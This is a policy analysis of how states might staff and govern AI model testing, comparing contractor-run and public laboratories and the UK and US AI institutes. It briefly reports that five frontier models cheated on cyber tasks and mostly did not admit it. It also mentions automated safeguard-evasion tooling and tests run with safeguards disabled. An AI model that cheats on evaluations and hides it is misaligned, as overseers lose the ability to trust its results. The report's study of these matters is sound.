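Sellafield, on the coast of north-west England, stores much of Britain's nuclear waste, some of it in crumbling ponds and silos from the 1950s. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a public body, owns the site. Sellafield Ltd holds the nuclear licence and employs about 10,000 people there.

In November 2008, the authority handed control of Sellafield Ltd to Nuclear Management Partners, a consortium of URS from the United States, Amec from Britain and Areva from France. It hoped the consortium would bring experience from big clean-up projects elsewhere. As at Los Alamos, the state reimbursed the site's costs and paid the consortium a fee for meeting targets. The contract could last 17 years, but the authority could end it at several points along the way.

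Auditors and MPs soon found that most of the site's major projects were late, but the authority still renewed the contract in October 2013. Fifteen months later, the government changed course and announced that Sellafield was too complex and uncertain for a private company to take responsibility for the whole site. It is hard to set a fair target for emptying a silo when nobody knows exactly what is in it. The authority took control in April 2016. The termination fee was only £430,000.

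The National Audit Office reported in 2018 that expected overspending on Sellafield's major projects had fallen from 60% of their original budgets in 2015 to 29%. The authority had achieved part of this by planning better, which a contractor could also have done. Since 2012 it had also cancelled three projects after spending £586 million on them.

Other problems continued under public ownership. In 2024, the auditors put the cost of finishing the clean-up at £136 billion, about 19% more than the estimate five years earlier. That October, a court fined Sellafield Ltd £332,500 for cybersecurity failings between 2019 and 2023. Private companies still do much of the construction work, but they no longer run the whole site.

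### Competitions that failed

The defence ministry also tried to hand its purchasing agency, Defence Equipment and Support, to a contractor. The agency spent about £14 billion a year on weapons and other equipment, and its projects were often late and over budget. Bernard Gray, a former ministry adviser, had recommended in a 2009 review that a contractor run the agency, and he later became its head. He argued that civil service pay rules kept the agency from hiring people who could negotiate with arms companies on equal terms.

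The ministry opened a competition in 2013 and planned to compare the bids with a reformed public agency. By November, one of the two remaining consortia had withdrawn, leaving only a group led by the American engineering company Bechtel. The defence secretary, Philip Hammond, cancelled the competition in December because he thought it too risky to continue with a single bidder.

The agency stayed public but won more freedom over pay and hired private companies to help reform it. This gave the state the main thing Gray had wanted from a contractor, without handing the agency to one. Problems remained, and in 2023 the House of Commons Defence Committee called the country's defence procurement system "broke".

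Even a competition with enough bidders can go wrong if the state can't judge the bids. In 2014, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority chose a new operator for 12 old nuclear sites, most of them closed Magnox power stations. A losing bidder sued, and the High Court ruled in 2016 that the authority had scored the bids wrongly. The authority paid the losers nearly £100 million and ended the new contract nine years early.

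A contest to run an AI testing laboratory could attract few suitable bidders and be hard to judge. The companies that know most about frontier models are the developers, which could not credibly test their own models for the state. Many of the remaining candidates are small or do paid work for developers. An official who can't tell a good evaluation from a poor one would also struggle to choose between bids.

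### What the state kept when it split defence research

In 2001, the British government had to decide which defence research and testing it could give up. The Defence Evaluation and Research Agency employed about 12,000 people, who developed military technology, tested equipment and advised the Ministry of Defence on what to buy. Ministers wanted private investment in the agency and first considered moving nearly all of it into a partnership with the private sector, but MPs objected, and American officials worried about sharing secrets with a company.

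The ministry therefore divided the agency in July 2001. About a quarter of the staff stayed in government as the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The rest became a company, QinetiQ, which the government sold in stages from 2003.

Dstl kept work that depended on secrecy, the trust of allies or impartial advice, including defence against chemical and biological weapons and analysis of what the armed forces needed. QinetiQ got most of the general research and the job of running the ministry's test ranges, where the forces try out missiles and aircraft. The ministry still owned the ranges, so in this part of the split a contractor was operating government sites.

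QinetiQ could now test equipment for the ministry while selling services to the companies that made it. The ministry required internal barriers between the two kinds of work. The ministry also came to depend on its former employees. In 2003, it gave QinetiQ a 25-year contract, worth up to £5.6 billion, to run the ranges, and in 2025 it extended the contract to 2033.

The sale drew heavy criticism. In 2007, the National Audit Office found that QinetiQ's ten most senior managers had turned investments of about £540,000 into shares worth £107 million. They had been public employees a few years earlier and had helped negotiate the terms with the first private investor.

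If AI evaluation were divided as the laboratories were in 2001, a contractor could run the computers and routine tests. The state would keep the classified work, such as testing whether a model can help with chemical weapons, and would make the final judgement on what the results mean. It would also need its own staff to repeat some of the contractor's tests, or it would have to take the results on trust.

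### Did public operation win?

Britain's experience with Sellafield suggests to some extent that public operation worked better than contractors, but its experience with the National Nuclear Laboratory, which does research on nuclear fuel and waste, does not. Serco, Battelle and the University of Manchester managed the laboratory from 2009 until September 2013, when their contract lapsed by mutual agreement. The UK government's *Management contract to run the National Nuclear Laboratory (NNL)* (2013) credits their "successful management" with turning it into a viable business.

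In March 2026, the laboratory was consulting on cutting about 200 of its 1,100 jobs because of financial pressure, according to a news report that the campaign group Salisbury CND reposted in *Research Cuts* (2026). A contractor might have made the same cuts, or might have avoided them by finding more outside customers.

When ministers took back NPL and the National Nuclear Laboratory, they did not blame the contractors. Both laboratories did scientific work that outside experts could assess. AWE and Sellafield each had a single site operator, huge one-off projects and a public owner that struggled to judge progress. The gap in difficulty between these two pairs is much larger than any difference that changing operators made within either pair.

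Britain could take the laboratories back fairly cheaply in all four cases because the staff worked for a separate company tied to the site. When the contract ended, the state took control of that company and the staff carried on working. QinetiQ's staff and know-how, by contrast, are part of a company that shareholders own. A government that hires a contractor to test AI could put the evaluators, test software and records into a separate company from the start, with a right to take that company back.

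## Keeping expert staff and the knowledge to judge their work

Britain could take its laboratories back because the people who did the work came with them. But a ministry that inherits a laboratory's staff still needs officials who can judge their work. Commissioning tests takes different skills from running them, because officials have to ask for the right test, notice when a method doesn't support its conclusion, and tell a minister how far to rely on the result.

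Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses the term "intelligent customer" for an organisation that knows what work it needs from contractors, can specify it, and can review the results. The regulator expects nuclear site operators to keep that ability among their own staff, however much they outsource.

### NASA before the Columbia accident

NASA had thousands of skilled contractors working on the space shuttle when Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. In 1996, it had handed most shuttle operations to United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The number of NASA's own employees on the programme more than halved between 1993 and 2002, by which time contractors made up about nine in ten of the workforce.

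During Columbia's launch, insulating foam from the fuel tank hit the left wing. Boeing engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater. The foam was about 400 times larger than the debris their predecessors had used to calibrate the program, and the engineer who ran it had used it only twice before. Crater predicted holes deeper than the heat-resistant tiles were thick, but the engineers discounted this because the program usually overestimated damage. NASA's managers accepted their conclusion that the shuttle could return safely, without pressing them on how far the foam was outside the program's tested range.

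The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, found that through years of job cuts and outsourcing, NASA had lost "layers of experience and hands-on systems knowledge" that it once used to oversee safety. Managers had also turned down requests from NASA and contractor engineers for pictures of the wing in orbit. The board therefore recommended a technical authority inside NASA with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs.

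A ministry could make the same mistake with an AI benchmark. A test that ranked last year's models well may reveal little about a model that solves nearly all of it, and an official who has never run such a test may not know to check for this.

### Weapons skills without nuclear tests

The American nuclear weapons laboratories have had to preserve a skill that they can no longer practise in full. Until the last US explosive nuclear test, in September 1992, designers learned by predicting test results and finding out whether they were right. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who interviewed designers in the early 1990s, argued that much of this knowledge was tacit, meaning that people learned it by working together and could not fully write it down. The skill could therefore disappear if a generation failed to pass it on.

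The government responded with a programme called stockpile stewardship. Scientists simulate weapons on supercomputers, check the simulations against data from more than 1,000 past tests, and run laboratory experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Los Alamos set up a multi-year course in which experienced designers taught newer ones. The directors of the three weapons laboratories must also report each year on the condition of the weapons and whether the country needs to resume testing, which gives staff a regular and serious reason to use what they know.

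In 1999, a commission led by retired admiral Henry Chiles warned that many of the experts were close to retirement and that the laboratories had little time to train successors. GAO judged in 2005 that the contractors' efforts to recruit and keep critical staff were generally effective. But without a nuclear test, nobody can fully check whether today's designers are as good as their predecessors.

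The programme also had a failure that cost about $69 million and delayed work on a warhead by about a year. The Y-12 plant once made a secret material for the warhead, known as Fogbank. When NNSA needed more of it in the 2000s, few records remained and almost everyone who had made it had left. The first new batches did not work properly. Engineers eventually discovered that modern purification was removing an impurity the material needed. The original makers had not known the impurity mattered, so even complete records would not have helped.

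A state could lose knowledge in the same way even if it owns its AI laboratory's test questions, software and results, as it would under an M&O contract. It would be safer to have newer staff regularly rerun old tests while the people who wrote them are still there to explain unexpected results.

NNSA uses other experts as well as its own officials to judge the weapons laboratories' work. Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's work, and in 2006 NNSA asked JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise the government, to check the laboratories' estimates of how long plutonium cores last. JASON agreed that, considering only the plutonium's ageing, most types would last at least a century. Officials still had to know enough to ask the question and to decide what the answer meant for building new cores.

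### What evaluators earn

Stewardship could offer scientists unique machines and decades of steady funding. AI institutes compete with developers that have better machines and pay much more.

Most American civil servants cannot earn a salary above $197,200 in 2026. A pay table from the NRC shows that the law ties this cap to level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees. CAISI's posts can pay up to this cap. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) offered between $121,785 and $197,200.

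Agencies can pay some staff more than the ordinary salary cap. *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST*, from the government's personnel office (OPM), sets maximum pay for senior scientific posts at $228,000 in agencies with a certified system for appraising performance, and $209,600 elsewhere. OPM can approve up to $253,100 for a critical post, and the president can approve more. Agencies can also offer a retention payment of up to 25% of salary, which would take someone at the ordinary cap to about $246,500. Bonuses count towards a limit on total pay, which is $292,300 for senior scientists in certified agencies, according to the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal.

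That is still below the salary range of $320,000 to $485,000 in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations*, an advertisement for work much like CAISSI's. The range was $500,000 to $850,000 in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Search and Knowledge Post-Training*, an advertisement for a job improving models after their initial training. Staff also receive equity in the company.

The best evidence on equity pay comes from Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing. Kabir (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that each employee cost an average of $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.28 million a year. Stock accounted for $1.1 billion of that quarter's $1.7 billion employee bill, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*.

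UK AISI pays more than ordinary civil service rates by adding a "technical allowance" to base salaries. Its September 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, offered £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, the base salary was £74,605 and the allowance made up the rest, nearly half of the total. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, about £21,600 a year at that level. But a copy of an April 2025 advertisement on Jobijoba gives the same £145,000 maximum, so the maximum had not changed in almost a year and a half.

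Contractor-run laboratories are exempt from the civil service pay cap. In the mid-2020s, Livermore typically advertised machine learning research jobs at roughly $150,000 to $230,000. The table compares these figures with the federal cap, assuming an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

| Employer | Job | Annual pay | Multiple of the federal cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model evaluations | $320,000–$485,000, before equity | 1.6–2.5 |
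| Anthropic | Post-training | $500,000–$850,000, before equity | 2.5–4.3 |
| Anthropic | Average cost of all staff | About $1.28 million, including equity | 6.5 |
| Livermore | Machine learning research | Roughly $150,000–$230,000 | 0.8–1.2 |
| CAISSI | Frontier assessment | $121,785–$197,200 | 0.6–1.0 |
| UK AISI | Testing safeguards | £65,000–£145,000 | 0.4–1.0 |

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* claims that total compensation for new PhDs joining AI companies is frequently twice the federal pay cap, and for senior researchers five times the cap or more. At the current cap, that is about $394,000 for new PhDs and about $986,000 or more for senior researchers.

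The claim about senior researchers holds up at Anthropic and may be too low, since the average employee there, including those who do no research, costs more than five times the cap. However, this accounting cost includes benefits and payroll taxes, so it is not the same as take-home pay. Without stock, it falls to roughly $450,000 a year, or 2.3 times the cap.

The claim about new PhDs is plausible but harder to check, because the advertisements do not give separate rates for them. The jobs site that carries Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) reports a median of $300,000 across 89 advertised research engineer salaries, about one and a half times the cap. A new PhD on that salary would need almost $100,000 a year in equity and bonuses to earn double the cap. That is likely at a leading developer but less likely at an ordinary AI company.

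### Faster hiring and borrowed staff

Special hiring rules mostly save time rather than money. For one of CAISI's technical posts, NIST used direct-hire authority, which an agency can get for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. This let NIST choose any qualified applicant without ranking them all or giving preference to veterans. NIST could extend the appointment to four years without another competition, but a new employee might first have to serve a one-year trial. The job would end after that year unless the agency certified in writing that keeping the person served the public interest.

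These powers help only if an institute can hire. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, none of the center's six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026. CAISSI also requires employees to be American citizens, whereas UK AISI may be able to hire people of any nationality. Because the field recruits worldwide, this difference could matter almost as much as pay.

Federal agencies can also borrow staff for up to four years under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which covers American universities, state governments, non-profits and federally funded research centers. The lender can keep paying its staff at its own rates and bill the agency, which is how the National Science Foundation has paid some visiting academics more than the federal pay limit. Companies cannot lend staff under the Act, and federal law generally forbids them from topping up a civil servant's government salary.

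"Special government employees" can keep outside jobs but may serve only 130 days in a year. The venture capitalist David Sacks advised the White House on AI under this arrangement until March 2026 (Mitchell 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). The arrangement would suit an expert who helps design a difficult test, but not someone who must run an institute's evaluations all year. CAISI also takes part in a research fellowship programme through the National Academies, and UK AISI takes some staff on secondment.

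Most of these arrangements recruit people for limited terms, which keeps an institute in touch with recent work at universities and elsewhere. But an evaluator who leaves after two or three years may take away the knowledge of why a test was built a certain way, as the makers of Fogbank took away knowledge of how to produce it. Institutes therefore need at least some permanent staff working alongside the visitors.

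Figures on turnover at the AI institutes are scarce. ABC News reported departures from CAISSI in November 2026 without giving a number. Institutes can also lose staff to other parts of government. The White House planned to move three senior CAISSI officials into its own offices, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information.

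High pay does not always keep people either. Kabir notes that a researcher left Meta after one year despite a pay package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. UK AISI gives its staff other reasons to stay, including freedom to publish and early access to several developers' models. A developer's own employees would rarely get early access to rival models.

### Shares and job moves

A researcher who moves from a developer to a testing institute may still own part of the developer. American law forbids federal employees to work on matters that affect their financial interests, unless they sell the investment or get a waiver. CAISI's technical staff must therefore declare their finances within 30 days of starting and every year after that. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell. If the employee keeps them and does not test the developer's models, a small institute may lose one of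 its few experts for some of its most important tests. Tests of rivals' models are also a problem, since someone with Anthropic shares could gain from a bad result for OpenAI.

Equity also discourages people from leaving developers, because it usually vests (becomes theirs to keep) over several years. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over safety concerns two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said this meant he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. Few researchers are likely to give up unvested equity for a government salary.

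An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer later has a different conflict of interest. US federal employees who are negotiating for a job with a company have to stay out of matters that affect it. After they leave government, they can usually work for the company, but they may not represent it to the government on specific cases they handled. British civil servants may need permission to take a new job and may have to wait before starting.

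Evidence from other agencies is mixed on whether staff favour firms that might later hire them. In 2018, the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of the Securities and Exchange Commission, by Ed deHaan and colleagues, found that lawyers who later joined firms defending clients against the commission had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. AI evaluators could also be motivated to please a future employer or to impress one with their skill. A developer may want to hire someone who has broken its safeguards, but may be less keen on someone who has told a minister to delay its product.

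A ban on hiring from developers would remove much of the conflict of interest, but it would also exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. UK AISI's technical staff include people who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Past employment can also become a political problem. In April 2026, the White House pushed out Collin Burns, CAISI's new director, after four days because of concerns about Burns's earlier work at Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post report. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

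It makes more sense to require former employees to sell their shares, bar them from working on their old employer's models for a fixed time, and have a second person check important findings. Small institutes will find even these measures difficult.

### Whether a contractor solves the problem

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a new federally funded research center for AI, partly because such a center could recruit outside the civil service. It could legally pay more, since for 2025 the government would generally reimburse a contractor up to about $671,000 for one employee's pay, more than three times the civil service cap. That would cover the salary in Anthropic's advertisement for an evaluations job, but not the average cost of an Anthropic employee when equity is included.

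A higher legal limit on pay does not provide the money to reach it, however. The Federation of American Scientists cites the Software Engineering Institute, a research center at Carnegie Mellon University, as a model for a full-sized center. The institute has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, or roughly $186,000 per person, including buildings and computers. A laboratory with that budget could match a developer's pay for a few people at most. Livermore is also exempt from the civil service cap, but its advertised salaries only slightly exceed it.

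British salaries support the same conclusion. In August 2026, The Alan Turing Institute (2026), a national research institute outside the civil service, advertised a post in its defence and security programme at £45,505 to £51,241, which is less than the lowest salary at UK AISI. Ministers can pay evaluators more through an allowance, without hiring a contractor.

The Federation of American Scientists also argues that a research center could attract people who want to publish and choose their own research questions, since some senior researchers have looked for university jobs despite much lower pay. This seems right, but a government institute can offer the same freedom if ministers allow it.

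The government also needs its own experts when a contractor runs the center. Before creating a federally funded research center, a US agency must show that it has enough expertise to evaluate it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that CAISI could oversee the new center and exchange staff with it. But a sponsor that pays salaries of up to $197,200 could easily lose its best people to the contractor's laboratory if the laboratory pays more, leaving the sponsor unable to judge the laboratory's work.

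The sponsor needs fewer people than the laboratory, but they have to be good enough to challenge it. They should be able to choose the questions, examine the raw results and repeat a sample of the tests on government computers. A few officials who only read reports would gradually lose these skills, as NASA did. Bruce and colleagues found that supervision of research contracts works better when the agency has relevant experts near the work. The sponsor also needs more than one expert in each subject, or a single resignation could leave it dependent on the contractor.

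### How much testing AI can take over

AI systems now do part of the testing, which could let a small institute manage with fewer people. CAISSI's cyber team runs both automated and human-assisted evaluations. UK AISI has a team building tools that search automatically for ways around a model's safeguards, and it was still recruiting for that team in September 2026, at every level from junior to principal scientist.

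Anthropic's filings give an idea of how quickly AI can take on work inside a developer. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, reports that the company's own use of Claude grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April, the monthly value of that use at list prices first exceeded monthly staff costs, excluding stock. Yet Anthropic had five times as many employees in September 2026 as at the end of 2024. This suggests that an organisation can automate heavily and still want many more experts. It does not show that automation saves no labour, because Anthropic's business was growing so fast that it might have needed even more people without AI.

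Anthropic's job advertisements show what some of these people do. Its evaluation engineers have to work out within hours whether a strange score comes from the model, the test software, the data or the computers. The *Research Engineer, Takeoff Intel* job includes reviewing and supervising AI-written code. Anthropic earlier offered $320,000 to $485,000 for the model evaluations job, and a later copy of the advertisement on another site gives a salary of $500,000 to $850,000. One advertisement is thin evidence, and the level of the job may have changed, but pay for good evaluators does not seem to be falling.

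Automation also lets a few people start more tests than they can watch, and nobody was watching UK AISI's cyber runs live in July 2026. Automated monitors can help, but someone still has to decide which alerts justify stopping a test.

A public institute faces two further problems if it relies on commercial AI models to do its testing. It has to pay the developers' prices, whereas a developer can run its own model at cost. It may also use a company's model to test another model from the same company, and the two could share blind spots. An institute can reduce this risk by using models from several developers and checking some of the results by hand.

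The larger saving may be for the officials who supervise a contractor. If AI agents can set up and repeat an evaluation cheaply, a sponsor with only a few experts could check far more of its contractor's work. The sponsor would need the contractor's code and raw results, and its own access to the models.

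## Government institutes that test with their own staff

A government that tests AI models with its own employees has no contractor to supervise. UK AISI and CAISSI both work this way. Three years after their governments announced them, UK AISI regularly publishes detailed tests of the strongest models, while CAISSI has largely stopped publishing and has no permanent director. Government operation can't explain this difference, since both institutes are run by governments.

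| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Center within NIST, part of the Commerce Department |
| Law establishing it | None | None |
| Yearly budget | Roughly $80–90 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million a year from a loan |
| Staff | More than three times CAISSI's | Less than a third of UK AISI's |
| Access to closed models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
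| Public reports on models | Frequent | Mostly halted since June 2026 |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

### Legal basis, money and access

UK AISI exists by ministerial decision, so ministers could merge it, close it or stop its publications without a vote in Parliament. CAISI goes back to an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute continued within NIST.

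In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the word "safety" from the institute's name. The Daily Signal quotes him complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the institute was expected at the time to shift from safety to speeding up AI development, but it kept testing models.

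Published figures for the two budgets differ slightly. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates UK AISI's funding at almost six times that. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Since UK AISI has more than three times as many staff, it has up to about twice as much money per person as CAISI. CAISI's loan lasts only two years, which makes it a poor basis for hiring people whose skills take years to build.

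Some of that money pays for computing. The British government promised UK AISI priority access to the country's public AI supercomputers when it founded the institute. CAISI rented cloud chips to test DeepSeek V4. Neither institute needs a large cluster to query a closed model, which normally runs on the developer's servers. An institute would need a smaller but extremely secure cluster to hold a closed model's weights.

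CAISI signed its first access agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. These memoranda of understanding set out how it would receive major new models before and after release. When it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST said that the older agreements now reflected Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI plan. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements later that month without explanation.

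UK AISI also relies on voluntary arrangements, and events in September 2026 showed how easily a third party could interrupt them. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked for new models to be held back from British testers, according to a Politico report cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That is a sensible aim for a cyber defence office, but UK AISI could only wait for the White House to withdraw the request.

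### How UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a UK AISI cyber range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range.

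Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that takes security seriously. Its design went through a security review and threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker might get in. According to the technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network has no intentionally planted route for an attacker. A model therefore has to find a weakness that the designers missed.

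This makes the test more realistic but a failure harder to interpret. A model that fails on a range with a known solution wasn't good enough, but one that fails on Zero Energy may have had no way in. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, which would have meant little if no other model had succeeded.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of 12 successes in a row is p¹², which is below 5% when *p* is less than about 0.78. Even with only 12 runs, the model's true success rate on this network is therefore very likely above 78%. Its success rate against a different network is much less certain, because all 12 runs attacked the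 same one.

UK AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. The institute has so far reported results only for OpenAI's models, but it expects to test other developers' models. It will soon need a harder range, because a test that a model passes every time can't show whether the next model is better.

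The result had no known effect on the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had already launched. The public response addressed possible victims, as it had after UK AISI's findings on Mythos in the spring. According to Constantin, the National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

UK AISI has a more direct effect on models when it finds a flaw that the developer can fix. Transformer notes that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable, which describe the models and their safety tests, both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. Developers have much more reason to fix a specific flaw in their safeguards than to hold back a product because it is very capable.

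UK AISI also publishes results that developers may not like. In July 2026, it reported that five frontier models had all cheated on cyber tasks and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute needs the goodwill of the companies it was criticising, so this is some evidence that they have not captured it. It isn't strong evidence, because a bad result for every model puts no company at a disadvantage to its rivals.

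UK AISI also publishes research that is less tied to any one model release. Its study of how conversational AI persuades people appeared in the journal *Science*. In a comparison of open and closed models, AISI found that open models now trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Such findings help a government estimate how long it has to prepare before anyone can download a model with a given ability.

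### What CAISSI's tests have led to

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, about two a month since its first access agreements. Some were of models that developers had not yet released, and NIST says developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), where experts from other agencies give regular feedback. The taskforce and the provision for classified testing let the government investigate questions that a private evaluator could not, but outsiders can't tell how thorough the classified tests are.

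In the documents where developers credit UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities, they credit CAISSI with none, according to Transformer. CAISSI may have found problems and reported them privately or in classified form. Transformer also describes the center's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, which suggests that lack of skill was not the main problem.

CAISI also had little influence when the government took its most forceful action against a model. By July 2026, the administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, formally made the decision on Anthropic's models. CAISI appears to have tested one of them only days before that model went offline, and Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, held technical meetings with Anthropic. But Transformer attributes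 the outcome mainly to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

The American government can do more than the British one about a model it considers dangerous, because the leading Western developers are under its jurisdiction and it controls exports. But it made little use of its own testers when it exercised that power. UK AISI has better connections to the rest of its government than the American testers have to theirs.

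### The halt to publication

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 9 June 2026 that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISSI to pause its public reports on AI models. Amrith Ramkumar's report relied on unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises it. The pause was to last while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI and cybersecurity, and it came amid concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISSI was expected to keep testing models for the government.

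Officials disagreed about the change. Some thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies contributed to the president's AI policy.

Security is a good reason to withhold some results, since a full account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker, but it is a weaker reason to withhold whole reports. UK AISI has continued to publish scores and test designs for this kind of dangerous ability, with advice from Britain's cyber defence authority.

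Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected to the halt on competitive grounds. In a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he told Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy director, that open findings help American researchers and the organisations that build benchmarks. He added that CAISSI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd supported a role for the National Security Agency, but wanted CAISSI to work alongside it and publish what it could.

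Despite the halt, NIST later released the assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that CAISSI and UK AISI had carried out in July. One release doesn't establish that CAISSI may report only on Chinese models, but if that is the rule, the public won't hear about weaknesses in the American models that most people in the United States use. Congress was asking about the missing reports in August, and the Associated Press found in November that publication was still stopped.

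Silence could also cost CAISSI staff, because the freedom to publish is one of the few attractions it can set against the developers' pay.

### Influence and independence

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly over the same months. The White House removed Collin Burns as director in April after four days. His successor, Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

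Meanwhile, the White House was becoming more involved in running the center. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to co-manage it. The three senior CAISI officials due to move to the White House would report to them. The Associated Press's November account of informal reporting to the White House came from two former government officials.

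Critics of the arrangement fear that politics will influence judgements about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that CAISI may soften or bury findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

The second view addresses a real problem, because CAISSI's work seems to have had little influence on the decisions about Mythos and Fable. The White House has also become more interested in overseeing AI. On 9 October, the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Testers with direct access to the people making such rules might have more influence than they had in June.

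But Cairncross was among the officials who stopped CAISSI's public reports, and his office asked developers to hold their models back from UK AISI. If CAISSI's senior staff answer to him, one office can decide whether the American findings are published and can also try to delay the British tests that might contradict them. The informal arrangement makes this worse, because a formal line of reporting would let Congress find out who received a warning and what they did about it.

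Britain's experience suggests that testers can be close to political leaders and still publish. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. UK AISI has kept publishing. The White House could likewise have listened more closely to CAISSI without controlling what it published.

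### Plans to enlarge CAISSI

Nearly everyone who has proposed reforming CAISSI wants it to be bigger, and OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give it more money and support. The proposed budgets range from two to more than 15 times its current allocation.

| Proposal | Yearly budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Not specified |
| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million | Not specified |
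| "CAISI+" | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | 80–150 technical staff |
| Institute for Progress | At least $84 million | 184 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million | Not specified |

The most detailed plan is "CAISI+", which the Federation of American Scientists proposes in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The plan would keep the center in the Commerce Department and give it separate directorates for evaluations, emergency response and research. In a crisis, the center's director would advise the president and the National Security Council directly.

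The CAISI+ plan also includes a computing site disconnected from outside networks and built to withstand attacks by foreign states. It could hold a developer's model weights and run tests that contain nuclear secrets. The site would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips because testing takes far less computing than training. Meta used 16,000 to train one version of Llama 3.1. The center would use the Energy Department's laboratories for less sensitive work.

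The 2025 plan set early 2027 as the target for full operation. Building the secure site and recruiting the full technical staff would start about a year in, and full capacity would take at least 18 months. In November 2026, CAISSI still had its $10 million allocation.

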